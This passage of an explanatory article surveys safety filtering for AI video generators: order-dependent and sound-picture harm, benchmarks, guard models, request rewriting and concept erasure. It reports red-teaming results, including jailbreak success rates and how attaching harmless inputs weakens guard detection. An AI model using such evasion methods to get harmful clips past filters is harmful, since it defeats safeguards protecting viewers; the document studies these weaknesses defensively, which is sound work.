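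The judge did much worse on shuffled video. It called 54% of the shuffled clips harmful, while a majority of viewers called only 11% harmful. The judge apparently reacts partly to what the frames contain, such as a person near a ledge, regardless of their order, so its scores understate how much order matters to people. Such a model may also raise false alarms on harmless clips that contain similar frames.

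### Does a video model solve the problem?

The proof doesn't apply to a checker that uses each frame's position. Suppose a check multiplies each frame's score in the stove example by the frame's position and adds the results. Forwards, the total is 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.22 + 4 × 0.31 = 2.15. Backwards, it is 1.25. The two clips now have different scores, so a threshold can separate them. However, this crude rule would also give 2.15 to a harmless clip with the same frame scores in the same order. Using positions makes it possible to detect order-dependent harm, but the model still has to learn which orders are harmful.

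*Expanding Language-Image Pretrained Models for General Video Recognition* (Ni, Peng and colleagues, 2022) introduces X-CLIP, which adapts CLIP, the model behind Q16, to video. X-CLIP lets frames exchange information and adds a code for each frame's position. Further layers then process the frames together before the model averages them. Because position can influence the result before the averaging, the proof doesn't cover X-CLIP.

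Cao and colleagues tested whether X-CLIP uses frame order in practice. They took 168 real clips of people performing actions, shuffled each clip's frames eight times, and used X-CLIP to score how well each version matched a text. The average score was 0.2429 in the correct order and 0.2430 after shuffling. The AUC for telling ordered clips from shuffled ones was 0.499, no better than guessing.

Their paper reports that the judge's response to shuffling is four orders of magnitude larger than X-CLIP's. This comparison means little, because the two models use different scales and the researchers tested them on different clips. The AUC is sounder evidence, but it is also limited because many actions are recognisable from the setting and equipment alone, as Sevilla-Lara and colleagues found. A model needs little information about order to match such a clip with a text, so its score may hardly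 change when the frames are shuffled, even if it could use order in other clips. The researchers didn't run X-CLIP on the harmful clips.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *IsoVRBench*, with a task that can be solved only from the order. They cut each generated clip into six segments, moved every segment to a new position, and paired the result with the original. In a sample of 45 pairs, people picked the original every time. The best of nine reward models, which score videos to help train generators, reached 60.8% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. The general-purpose model GPT-4.1 reached 58.9%. Giving the models more frames raised their average accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points and lowered GPT-4.1's.

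Sadhu and Cooper tested open models on multiple-choice questions about videos, with the frames in the correct order and then shuffled. In 38 of 41 comparisons, they found no clear advantage for the correct order. Some of their test sets are small, though, and some of the questions may be answerable with the frames in any order.

Newer models seem to use frame order to some extent. *Moment-Video* (2026) asks 1,000 questions about brief events in videos. Shuffling the frames lowered a recent Qwen model's accuracy from 27.3% to 19.4%. Recent Gemma and Intern models dropped by 5.2 and 2.4 percentage points.

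None of these three studies tests safety filtering, but they suggest that a service can't assume its filter takes frame order into account just because the filter uses a video model. The simplest test is to run the filter on clips whose meaning depends on direction, once forwards and once backwards, and see whether the result changes. Some researchers now train detectors specifically on harmful sequences.

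### A first order-aware detector

Cao and colleagues also tried a detector that takes order into account, using the same Qwen model that served as their judge. It separated clips that had got past the filter from their own shuffles with an AUC of 0.74. A check that scores each frame separately gets exactly 0.50, because a clip and its shuffle always have the same score. The ratings from the human study reached 0.84.

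The test is partly circular, as the researchers admit. They selected clips whose ordered versions this model had rated as harmful, without regard to how it rated the shuffled versions. The shuffled clips would therefore tend to score lower even if shuffling only changed the model's scores at random. The human ratings make it unlikely that this selection explains the whole difference, but they don't show how much of the 0.74 it explains. In a cleaner test, people or an unrelated model would choose the harmful clips.

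The task is also easier than the one a real service faces. A service has to separate harmful clips from the harmless ones its users make, which are almost never shuffled versions of harmful clips. Cao and colleagues did not measure how often the detector would wrongly block such harmless clips. It flagged none of the 64 controls, but a detector that wrongly blocks nearly 5% of harmless clips could do the same by chance. The controls also came from plainly harmless requests, so they don't include difficult cases such as safety films. Combining the detector with per-frame checks reduced misses but did not eliminate them.

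## Can the harm be stopped before the video exists?

Stopping a harmful request early saves the computation needed to render the clip, but a request describes only a small part of the video. *TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two men having a heated argument in a parking lot. The request breaks no rule, but the video model has to fill several seconds with movement, and a shove or a punch is a plausible way for the scene to continue, even if the user never wanted a fight.

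A starting image adds detail but doesn't determine what happens in the video. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a photograph of hands beside a knife that can become a cooking clip or a scene of self-harm, depending on the request. A check of the photograph alone has to give the same verdict in both cases.

An older dataset shows that harmful requests and harmful videos are only loosely connected. *SAFESORA* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 14,711 requests and 57,333 videos made from them. 48.6% of the requests were rated potentially harmful, but people marked only 23.7% of the videos as harmful when judging them alongside their requests. The generators of the time often failed to follow instructions, which probably explains much of the difference. Some harm also seems to have appeared without an explicit request. For example, a request for "a war video" could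 produce a rifle without mentioning one. The label for drugs and weapons applied to 1.8% of the harmful requests and 10.4% of the harmful videos, though part of that gap may come from the labelling, since GPT-4 did the first sorting of the requests and people labelled the videos.

### Word lists and text classifiers

Word lists stopped only 4.0% of the temporal benchmark requests in the study by Cao and colleagues, but they do somewhat better when the harm is in the wording. Liang and colleagues tested one on the open model CogVideoX with 280 jailbreak requests covering all 14 benchmark categories, and it lowered the attack success rate from 55.6% to 44.1%. Toxic-BERT, a trained classifier that rates how toxic a text is, lowered the rate only to 54.5%.

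Zou and colleagues found the opposite ranking with 700 plainly worded harmful requests. Their attack success rates, averaged over the same 14 categories, were:

| Defence | Pixverse 5.5 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 70.0% | 70.3% | 90.7% |
| Word list | 62.3% | 58.7% | 82.4% |
| Toxic-BERT | 45.9% | 34.6% | 68.3% |
| Rewriting by a general language model | 31.3% | 42.2% | 51.6% |
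| TrajShield | 15.6% | 16.0% | 20.9% |

The choice of requests may explain the disagreement. People write jailbreak requests to avoid sounding harmful, which removes the signal that a toxicity classifier depends on. Toxicity is also a poor predictor of what a video will show, because a calm, polite sentence can describe a stabbing.

### Harmless pictures with harmless requests

SafeGen-Bench tests what happens when a user supplies a starting image as well as a request. It has 392 image-request pairs in ten categories. Ma and colleagues gathered the images from public collections, web searches and the first frames of videos. GPT-4o drafted a request to go with each image, and the researchers edited the requests by hand. Few of the photographs showed the interactions needed for the violence, discrimination and crime categories, so the researchers cut people out of separate pictures and pasted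 them onto a shared background.

Five generators animated the pairs, and GPT-4o gave each clip an unsafety score, with higher scores meaning more harm. The researchers also ran guard models on the inputs, using Llama Guard for the requests and LLaVA-Guard for the starting images.

| Category | Mean unsafety score, five generators | Guards working on one input |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 38.5 | Mostly failed |
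| Violence and extremism | 38.5 | Mostly failed |
| Sexual content | 38.4 | Did better |
| Self-harm | 37.1 | Did better |
| Animal cruelty | 30.8 | Mostly failed |
| Copyright and trademarks | 30.7 | Mostly failed |
| Privacy | 28.5 | Did better |
| Celebrities and politics | 26.5 | Mostly failed |
| Misinformation | 16.9 | Mostly failed |
| Hate and discrimination | 16.0 | Mostly failed |

In the seven categories marked "mostly failed", the failure rate was about 80%. Even in a category marked "did better", the text guard could miss most requests, since it stopped only 35% of those involving self-harm. It stopped none of the misinformation requests.

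The text guard outperformed the image guard in the three categories with better results, which Ma and colleagues attribute to requests that name the harmful act. Those pairs are not composed harm in the strict sense, because the text is harmful on its own. The failures in the other categories are better evidence of what happens when both inputs look innocent.

Here too, a weak generator can look safe. Runway's Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest average unsafety score, 17.1, but it also had the lowest quality score, and its clips matched the violent requests poorly. All five generators date from around 2024, and newer ones may follow the same requests more faithfully. SafeGen-Bench also contains only pairs meant to produce harm, so it can't measure how often the same guards would refuse to animate ordinary photos.

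### Checking the text and the image together

*ConceptGuard* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that combines the image and the request before making a decision. CLIP converts both into lists of numbers. An attention layer then adjusts each list based on the other, and a small network sets how much weight each gets. The detector compares the combined result with 200 unsafe concepts, ranging from shoplifting to torture, and returns the closest matches.

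The researchers made their own training data, ConceptRisk, with 40 examples of each concept, or 8,000 in total. The language model Grok-3 wrote harmful requests and image descriptions along with harmless rewrites of each, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew the pictures. Mixing the versions gives cases in which both inputs are harmful, only the text is, or only the image is. Accuracy on the plainly worded cases was:

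| Detector | Both harmful | Only text harmful | Only image harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text only | 64.6% | 64.6% | 50.0% |
| CLIP, image only | 77.9% | 50.0% | 77.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.5% | 95.9% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 94.8% | 94.9% | 83.7% |
| Latent Guard (text) plus CLIP (image) | 99.7% | 99.7% | 77.3% |
| ConceptGuard | 99.4% | 99.1% | 94.4% |

A detector that checks only the text or only the image can only guess when the harm is in the other. General models that accept both, such as LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL, still missed many harmful images that came with innocent text. ConceptGuard's advantage is largest on these cases. It was also more accurate on 2,085 cases adapted from the 2024 benchmark by Miao and colleagues, scoring 96.0% overall against 88.2% for Qwen. About a quarter of the original requests in that set belong to the three temporal categories, but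 the overall figure doesn't show how well ConceptGuard did on them.

The larger gap is that every harmful test case contains at least one harmful input. Ma and colleagues present ConceptGuard as an answer to risks that arise when text and image interact, but they never tested a harmless image with a harmless request. Nobody has yet shown that ConceptGuard would catch the pairs on which single-input guards failed in SafeGen-Bench.

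ConceptGuard alters a risky request instead of refusing it. It finds the 15 unsafe concepts closest to the request and weakens them in the numerical version of the text during the early denoising steps, while an image editor removes the closest one from the starting picture. On 100 harmful requests to CogVideoX, the share of harmful videos fell from 90% to 10%. Editing only the picture left 62% harmful, because the text still determined what happened next.

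In a control in the same experiment, the researchers suppressed randomly chosen concepts from a single category, whatever the request was about, and the harmful share still fell to between 60% and 68%. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come simply from disturbing the scene. The experiment measured only harmfulness, not how much of the harmless part of each scene survived. A false alarm would give a user with a harmless request an altered picture, possibly with no explanation.

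### Rewriting the request

Another approach keeps the user's idea and changes the part that leads to harm. T2VShield, by Liang and colleagues, rewrites requests this way and also checks the finished video. A model interprets the request, lists the risky elements, rewrites them and then checks its own result. The system guides the model with similar harmful and harmless examples retrieved from a pool of 860. The output check examines the whole clip, segments of about 15 frames and segments of about 5 frames, using both an image classifier and written descriptions of the footage.

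On the open model Open-Sora, T2VShield reduced the attack success rate from 52.9% to 17.2%. The paper's breakdown by component gives 22.4% for the complete system, so the exact figure is uncertain. The breakdown is still useful for comparing stages:

- Simple rewriting left 51.1% of attacks successful.
- Adding step-by-step reasoning lowered this to 44.7%.
- Adding the retrieved examples lowered it to 29.7%.
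- Adding the output check lowered it to 22.4%.

By this count, about three-quarters of the improvement over simple rewriting came from steps taken before any video was generated. The retrieved examples helped most, which suggests that a rewriting model needs examples that show the boundary between safe and unsafe requests, as well as an instruction to be safe.

The same system reduced attack success from 31.3% to 14.7% on Pika and from 75.5% to 9.1% on Kling, both commercial services. Video quality on 300 harmless requests barely changed. The system takes about 17 seconds per request on a high-end processor, while a word list takes about a thousandth of a second. The attack success rates are averages across all categories, so they don't show whether rewriting works for harm that unfolds over time.

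TrajShield addresses that problem directly. Zou and colleagues use a language model to separate a request into the scene, the user's general intention and the action, which it writes out as a beginning, a middle and an end. This fills in events that the request left unsaid. The model then gives each stage three risk scores: one for what it shows, one for the change from the previous stage, and one for where events appear to be heading. The highest score counts:

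*r*ₖ = max(content, transition, outlook).

In the parking-lot example, suppose the threshold is 0.5. The opening argument scores 0.1, 0 and 0.4, and it passes because its highest score is below the threshold. In the middle stage, one man steps forward and jabs a finger at the other's chest, which scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. This stage fails even though a picture of it would look fairly harmless. TrajShield keeps the men, the parking lot and the opening, and rewrites the action from the middle stage onward, perhaps so that the men keep shouting but stay apart. If every stage passes, the request goes to the generator unchanged.

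The researchers tested six commercial generators with 50 requests per category. Averaging their results across the generators gives the following attack success rates:

| Category | No added defence | TrajShield |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential action | 59.7% | 14.3% |
| Dynamic variation | 67.7% | 15.2% |
| Coherent contextual | 72.3% | 13.3% |
| All 14 categories | 70.2% | 17.8% |

This is the best evidence so far that a service can reduce temporal harm before rendering. Sora 2 also produced a video judged harmful for 98% of coherent-contextual requests, which supports the suspicion that Cao and colleagues found zero for such requests because their generator was weak. The 98% may be too high, since the judge, GPT-4o, tends to over-flag this category. Across all categories, though, rates based on the majority verdicts of three human annotators were within about 1.5 percentage points of the automatic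 rates on the three generators where the researchers compared them.

In an ablation test that removed TrajShield's final rewriting stage, sequential-action requests succeeded on Kling 64% of the time, compared with 28% with no defence at all. For coherent-contextual requests, the rates were 72% and 42%. This may be because the earlier stages spell out an escalation that the user had only implied, which gives the generator clearer instructions for producing it. If so, a partly working version of TrajShield could be worse than no defence. Results also depend on the choice of language model, with sequential-action success on Kling ranging from 4% to 18% across five models.

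On 300 everyday requests, TrajShield hardly changed how well the videos matched the text, except for a small drop on Veo. But everyday requests are an easy test. A screenwriter may legitimately want an argument to end in a fight, which TrajShield is designed to change, and the study doesn't report how often it alters such requests. The events TrajShield predicts may also differ from what the generator produces with a given seed.

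### Steering a model away from a concept

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) changes the numerical representation of the request's words inside the generator, whereas the methods described so far change the words themselves or the picture. The service first lists phrases describing content to avoid, and the representations of those phrases define a region of unsafe meaning. SAFREE then removes each word of the request in turn and measures how far the rest lies from that region. If removing a word moves the request clearly further away, that word was contributing to the unsafe meaning.

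SAFREE then subtracts the unsafe part of that word's representation. In two dimensions, for example, if the unsafe phrases all lie along the horizontal axis and the word is at (3, 4), subtraction moves it to (0, 4) and keeps whatever else the word contributes. In general, with *P* as the projection onto the unsafe region, the representation *p* becomes (*I* − *P*)*p*. A further step keeps the result within the range of meanings in the original request.

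Yoon and colleagues report that SAFREE reduces unsafe images by 22% compared with other methods that need no training. Its results on video are weaker. On CogVideoX, Liang and colleagues found that it lowered attack success from 55.6% to 55.3%, and in the ConceptGuard experiment it lowered the share of harmful videos from 90% to 80%. Part of the harm in that experiment came from the starting image, which SAFREE's text processing can't affect.

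Concept erasure tries to make the generator unable to produce certain content. The crudest version trains the model to increase its error on harmful examples. When Liang and colleagues did this to CogVideoX, the attack success rate fell to 0.1%, but the score for how well videos matched harmless requests fell by almost half. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real videos, for which lower is better, rose from 475 to 1,470. The model became safer mainly because it became much worse at making videos. *T2VUnlearning* (2025) describes a more careful method that confines the training to the target concept and penalises changes to everything else.

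Erasure can also fail partway through a clip. In *FADE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) show an erased parachute reappearing for a few frames mid-video. A clip's average score can hide this, so they also report the difference between the highest frame score and the average. For frames scoring 0.02, 0.03, 0.80 and 0.03, the difference is 0.58.

FADE first edits the connections that link words to images, redirecting each unwanted concept toward a harmless one. It then adds a small network for each concept, whose strength varies from frame to frame, and trains it with an extra penalty on the worst frames. These networks switch on only when the request resembles their concept. The researchers erased 16 concepts at once from a small Wan2.1 model and measured how much of nine everyday objects remained in the frames:

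| Method | Average object presence | Distance from real video |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 77.8% | 147 |
| T2VUnlearning | 65.7% | 216 |
| SAFREE | 52.6% | 213 |
| VideoEraser | 15.5% | 203 |
| FADE | 4.9% | 159 |

T2VUnlearning was developed on other generators, so this comparison may understate how well it works. When FADE's added networks were made to treat every frame alike, average erasure stayed about the same, but the gap between the worst frame and the average tripled. A service that judged erasure by clip averages would have missed this difference.

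Nudity was harder to erase than parachutes. FADE reduced the share of frames flagged for nudity from 84% to 19%, so the highest-score rule would still block at least 19% of clips.

Erasure can also degrade the video in ways that a harm score may not show. *CleanVideo* (2026) lists flicker and inconsistent motion among the problems that arise when image methods are extended to video. According to *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models* (2026), a method may appear to succeed because the person, the scene or the motion has collapsed.

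### Harm made of permitted steps

An action is harder to erase than an object because it exists only as a change over time. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, tried to remove 20 violent or rough actions, including kicking, stabbing and choking. Their method, MUTE, runs the generator's prediction twice at each denoising step, once with the full request and once with the action word neutralised. The difference between the two predictions estimates what that word contributes. MUTE amplifies this difference and subtracts it, mostly in the parts of the picture where it is largest. This adds about 47% to the rendering time.

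On Wan2.1, MUTE lowered a score for the action's presence by an average of 1.24, compared with 1.09 for VideoEraser, 0.50 for T2VUnlearning and 0.33 for a method adapted from images. In a blind comparison, 17 volunteers gave MUTE 58% of their votes for suppressing the action and VideoEraser 12%, and were undecided on the rest. On CogVideoX the reduction was smaller, and the score rose for 6 of the 20 actions, including shooting.

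These scores may not measure whether an action was removed. They come from X-CLIP, the model whose scores hardly changed when Cao and colleagues shuffled the frames of real clips. When Liu and Zhang replaced the estimated contribution with a random change of the same size, they still got about two-thirds of the suppression on the five actions they checked. The volunteers' votes are better evidence, but they compare two methods and don't show how often the action was gone.

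MUTE's main limitation for harm made of permitted steps is that it intervenes in the generator only if the request contains the action word. A version set to remove punching would not change the video of the men in the parking lot, because the request doesn't include the word "punch".

Choosing what to erase is also hard. The clip of a child reaching toward a hot stove shows a child, a kitchen, a stove and an outstretched hand, and a model that couldn't produce these would be useless for family scenes. Erasing burns wouldn't help if the clip ends with the hand just above the burner. A service could try to erase the whole event, "a child touching a hot stove", as one concept. But FADE activates based on the single closest match between a word in the request and a word in the concept's name, so ordinary requests about children or stoves might trigger it. The service would also have to think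 of every dangerous sequence in advance.

Erasure therefore suits harm that can be named and looks much the same across videos, such as nudity or a particular person's face. When the harm comes from a sequence of events, methods that evaluate the whole sequence are more likely to work. TrajShield's transition score is designed for this, and TrajShield accordingly gets good results on the temporal categories.

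### Training on what people prefer

In preference training, people watch two clips made from the same request and choose the safer one, without having to name the harm. Developers use many such choices to adjust a model. Because people see whole clips, their choices can reflect a threat that builds up gradually, even if no single frame shows it.

The main public dataset is still SafeSora, from 2024, which contains 51,691 comparisons of video clips. Dai and colleagues asked people to judge separately which clip was more helpful and which was less harmful, so that they wouldn't have to trade one against the other. People judged each clip together with its request, because a clip can look innocent until one knows what it was meant to show. The researchers used the data to train a moderation model and a model that rewrites requests, and to fine-tune a video generator.

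None of SafeSora's 12 harm labels is specifically for harm that depends on the order of events. The labels cover subjects such as sexual content, violence and crime. Annotators ticked any that applied before choosing the safer clip, which may have drawn their attention to subject matter. The clips also came from early generators that often failed to follow the request, so many probably contained no meaningful sequence to judge. A model trained on these choices would learn about order-dependent harm only from the cases that happened to appear.

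## What changes when sound and picture are judged together?

A service can cheaply extend a picture filter to sound by transcribing any speech and checking the transcript with a text classifier. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this as the conventional way to moderate audio, but object that it discards hostile tone, urgency and background sounds.

It also discards timing. In the earlier example, a new pupil reads a story aloud while the class laughs. The reading is going well if the laughter follows a funny line, but the class is mocking the pupil if it follows a word the pupil stumbled over. The transcript contains the same story in both cases, and a few sampled frames could also look the same.

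### Why two separate checks fall short

A better filter might score the full soundtrack with an audio classifier, score the pictures separately, and block the clip if either score passes a threshold. It would block the mocking clip only if the pictures or the soundtrack scored too high alone. But then it would also block every other clip with the same pictures or soundtrack, whichever scored too high.

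Adding the two scores doesn't solve the problem in general. Cheerful music over a funeral mocks the mourners, and a funeral march over a rival's birthday party could be a threat. If the music is swapped, both clips are harmless. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the scores for the funeral and party pictures, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ the scores for the funeral march and the cheerful music. Then

(*p*₁ + *s*₂) + (*p*₂ + *s*₁) = (*p*₁ + *s*₁) + (*p*₂ + *s*₂).

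The left side is the total for the two harmful clips and the right side is the total for the two harmless ones. If both harmful clips score above the threshold, at least one harmless clip must as well. A filter can separate the harmful clips from the harmless ones only if it considers picture and sound together.

People readily recognize harm that appears only when sound and picture are combined. Wang and colleagues built a set of 2,983 videos with sound alongside their silent ones. People who watched the harmful videos in full judged them harmful 98% of the time, compared with 4% for people who were given the picture and sound separately. Across the whole study, the strongest of more than 30 AI models detected fewer than 45% of the harmful videos. Further training on the dataset raised detection accuracy by more than 60 percentage points on the strongest models, so the weakness seems fixable.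 However, the training and test videos came from the same production process, so the gain may not carry over to other videos.

Models can also mistake safe scenes for unsafe ones. In *MCBench*, Luong, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,196 scenes, each with a picture, a sound clip and a written remark. The scenes come in safe and unsafe versions that differ in only one or two details. The best models reached about 64.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. In the scenes about crime, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 73% of the unsafe versions but only 33% of the safe ones. Luong and colleagues found that models tend to focus on one worrying cue and ignore evidence that explains it. Accuracy rose when a written description replaced the picture, so some of the errors came from misreading the picture. The study used still pictures rather than video, and most of the models it tested are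 old by late 2026.

### Testing every combination of inputs

*Multi2AV-Safety* tests generators that accept text, images, audio and video. There are 11 ways to combine at least two of these: six pairs, four triples and all four together. The benchmark has 11,024 requests across these combinations, and every request is harmful as a whole. The researchers sort them by how many inputs would be harmful alone:

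| Type of harm | Inputs harmful alone | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Composed | None | 1,450 |
| Diluted | Some | 7,224 |
| Full | All | 2,350 |

To build the set, the researchers had a language model rewrite each description of a harmful scene as a harmless scene with the same people and setting. They turned both versions into images, speech and video, then mixed them. Three reviewers checked the AI-generated material in two rounds.

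Four generators then received the requests and made clips of about five or six seconds. Three AI safety experts watched all 32,592 clips with their soundtracks. An attack counted as successful only if most of the experts agreed that the clip showed the intended harmful scene. The success rates were:

| Generator | All tested requests | Composed, two inputs | Composed, three inputs | Composed, four inputs |
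|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 91.65% | 85.7% | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 78.76% | 67.0% | 76.0% | Not tested |
| MiniMax-H3 | 73.20% | 61.9% | 66.0% | 70.0% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 34.02% | 24.3% | 44.5% | 74.0% |

Inputs that are harmless alone therefore often produce a harmful clip when combined. The four-input column covers only 50 requests, so its figures are rough. The overall figures aren't fully comparable across models, because daVinci-MagiHuman received fewer than half of the requests and MiniMax-H3 received none that paired text with audio.

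Seedance 2.0 is a commercial service with its own safeguards, and the other three are open models. Seedance returned no video for 3,804 requests, which the researchers counted as refusals. About 52% of the 7,220 videos it made were harmful. The safeguards help, but they let through many requests that led to harm.

Seedance's success rate was highest, at 65.87%, for text combined with audio and video, and lowest, at 5.54%, for image, audio and video without text. Every combination with text had a higher rate than every combination without it. Text may give the generator more precise instructions, or the service may refuse requests without text more often. The published results don't give refusals for each combination, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

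### What the guard models caught

The researchers also gave the requests to eight existing guards and to PerceptGuard, a guard they built themselves. Recall was:

| Guard | Inputs it can use | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PerceptGuard | Text, image, audio, video | 86.06% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | Text, image, audio, video | 71.50% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Text, image, audio, video | 61.35% |
| SingGuard | Text, image | 59.58% |
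| Shieldstral | Text, image | 40.06% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 35.52% |
| Nemotron-Guard | Text, image | 33.90% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Text | 32.11% |
| SafeWatch | Text, video | 9.72% |

A request that a guard couldn't process counted as a miss. This partly explains the low score of SafeWatch, a video guard, because half of the requests contained no video. It still caught only about a fifth of the requests it could process. The researchers had used Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model, to screen the requests before human review, which may have affected its score.

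A guard model that flags too much can still score well on recall. SingGuard caught 96% of harmful requests that combined text and an image, and PerceptGuard caught 85%. But SingGuard also flagged 68% of 428 harmless image-text pairs chosen because one part looks alarming by itself.

To test the effect of dilution, the researchers added one, two and then three harmless inputs to each of 100 harmful ones, which they left unchanged. The table shows the share of requests each guard caught and the share that led each generator to make a harmful clip.

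| | One harmless input | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by Qwen3-Omni | 79% | 70% | 60% |
| Caught by GuardReasoner-Omni | 73% | 59% | 56% |
| Caught by PerceptGuard | 76% | 89% | 79% |
| Harmful clip from LTX-2 | 97% | 95% | 86% |
| Harmful clip from MiniMax-H3 | 79% | 73% | 83% |
| Harmful clip from Seedance 2.0 | 30% | 28% | 36% |

The harmless inputs made the two existing guards much less reliable but did little to stop the generators from producing harmful content. A user could therefore weaken such a filter just by attaching ordinary pictures or recordings. PerceptGuard was less affected, although with one harmless input it caught slightly fewer requests than Qwen3-Omni.

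### How GuardReasoner-Omni learns to explain its verdicts

GuardReasoner-Omni writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Zhu and colleagues collected 181,000 labelled examples from existing safety datasets and had larger models write step-by-step reasoning for each label. They then trained small models, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, to imitate that reasoning.

Next, they ran the trained model several times on each example and kept the ones it got right only some of the time. They then trained it on these borderline cases with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase its reward. The guard judges both a user's request and an AI system's reply, and receives half a point for each correct verdict. Overly long reasoning lowers the score, but only if both verdicts are correct, so the penalty doesn't discourage longer reasoning on hard cases.

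This stage mainly made the smaller model faster, by cutting its average output from 278 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 177. The model's F1 score for judging requests rose only slightly, from 85.3% to 86.2%.

The guard's results on audio vary widely. The smaller model has an F1 of 100% on a set of harmful written requests converted to speech, but only 42% on MuTox, a set of toxic speech in many languages. A transcript would preserve nearly everything that matters in the first set, so the perfect score isn't evidence that the guard can interpret tone.

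Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their data is mostly single inputs and pairs. This may be why the guard's recall in *Multi2AV-Safety* was 74% on requests with two inputs but about 61% on those with three or four.

### How PerceptGuard relates joint risk to separate risks

PerceptGuard gives each input a risk score from 0 to 1 during training, and gives the whole request another. Suppose that it scores pictures of the pupil at 0.2 and a recording of laughter at 0.3. The labels in the training data mark each one as harmless but the combination as harmful. In such a case, the joint risk should exceed the higher separate risk by at least 0.2:

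joint risk ≥ max(0.2, 0.3) + 0.2 = 0.5.

If the model scores the combination at 0.35, the penalty is 0.15, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. At 0.5 the penalty disappears, but the guard would still pass the request because it flags only scores above 0.5. The researchers therefore also use ordinary training on the labels, which pushes the scores of harmful requests toward 1 and those of harmless requests toward 0.

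The model could satisfy the first rule by raising the risk of every combination. To prevent this, another rule says that when the inputs and their combination are all harmless, the joint risk may be at most 0.05 above the higher of the separate risks. If the laughter follows the funny line, the same scores of 0.2 and 0.3 should give a joint risk of at most 0.35. For diluted harm with one harmful input, the joint risk may be at most 0.05 below that input's own risk. A spoken threat that scores 0.8 alone should still score at least 0.75 when paired with a photograph of a lake.

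The model also learns to write explanations and to recognise how a request disguises its purpose. In use, it can give a verdict without writing anything, which saves time. The researchers added these parts one at a time:

- Training on labels alone gave a recall of 71.43%, almost the same as GuardReasoner-Omni's.
- The rules relating joint and separate risks raised it to 76.24%.
- Learning to write explanations raised it to 82.18%.
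- Learning to recognise disguised intentions raised it to 86.06%.

The risk rules thus account for about a third of the gain. They apply only to the 9,329 training examples, out of 87,211, that have separate labels for their parts. AI models wrote those labels, and human experts checked a tenth of them and agreed with 95.4% of those.

Half of the composed-harm requests in the benchmark split an event into pieces that are harmless alone but harmful in sequence. PerceptGuard caught 92% of these and GuardReasoner-Omni caught 52%. But even the version of PerceptGuard trained on labels alone caught 82%, so the risk rules explain little of the difference. A more likely reason is that PerceptGuard's training data included examples of the same type of attack. The researchers kept the test scenes out of training, but an unfamiliar type of attack could be harder to catch.

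PerceptGuard's training examples with more than one input always paired text with an image, audio or video, never an image with audio. It still caught 97% of the harmful benchmark requests that combined an image and audio, so what it learned seems to carry over to new pairings. It did less well on requests that combined an image and video, catching 74% of the harmful ones, compared with 78% for GuardReasoner-Omni.

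To measure false alarms, the researchers took harmful requests apart and kept only the harmless inputs. PerceptGuard wrongly flagged 8.55% of 550 combinations of these inputs, compared with 10.18% for Qwen3-Omni and 24.00% for GuardReasoner-Omni. It wrongly flagged 42.5% of the 428 harder image-text pairs, which was still the lowest rate of the six guards tested.

If one request in a hundred were harmful, only about 9% of the requests that PerceptGuard blocked would be harmful, even with a rate of 8.55%.

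### Why repeating the harm is an easier test

Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, presented 972 harmful requests in 24 forms each, including text, speech, pictures and combinations of these. They measured how often AI models replied with harmful content, counting only cases in which the model understood the input. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of harmful replies was 7% with one type of input, 20% with two and 28% with sound, picture and text together.

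Combining inputs weakened the model's safety training even when every input expressed the same request. But a guard can catch such a request by detecting the harm in any one input, so the test doesn't measure harm that appears only when inputs are combined. PerceptGuard caught 99% of these requests with or without its risk rules. The benchmark also scores language models' replies, so it can't show how often a video generator would produce harmful footage.

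### Judging finished videos with sound

The guard results in *Multi2AV-Safety* are for requests, before any video exists. A guard that catches 86% of harmful requests might catch more or less of the harm in finished clips. The paper also reports F1 scores on the SafeSora dataset of 58% for GuardReasoner-Omni and 67% for PerceptGuard, but this test supplied only text and video, so it doesn't measure how well they judge a soundtrack.

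More direct evidence comes from the three AI models (Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite) that judged the benchmark's finished clips alongside the three experts. The models all agreed on only 62.29% of the clips, while the experts all agreed on 96.26%. The experts had a description of the intended scene, which probably helped them agree.

The AI models also found less harm, with a majority verdict of "harmful" for 49% of the clips, compared with 76% for the experts. If the researchers had relied on the AI judges, Seedance's attack success rate would have been about 26% instead of 34%, and LTX-2's 55% instead of 92%. People who inspected the errors found that the models had missed harm conveyed jointly by sound and picture, as well as harmful text and symbols in the frames. An automatic filter that used these models to check finished videos could miss the same things.

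*CLARA* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for hateful videos from social media. It divides each video between spoken sentences and keeps silences longer than a second as separate segments. For each segment, the detector combines the sound, the frames, the transcript and any on-screen text. Another part of the model then relates the segments to one another, so that a remark can be judged in the context of what came before.

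Zhang and colleagues also tested a version with the transcript but without the sound, so the comparison comes close to measuring what sound adds beyond the transcript. For reference, the table also shows the accuracy of labelling every video "not hateful".

| Dataset | Every video "not hateful" | Detector without sound | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateMM | 59.9% | 75.1% | 87.9% |
| MultiHateClip, English | 67.2% | 70.1% | 76.3% |
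| MultiHateClip, Chinese | 67.1% | 70.4% | 77.9% |
| DeHate | 68.3% | 66.2% | 73.5% |

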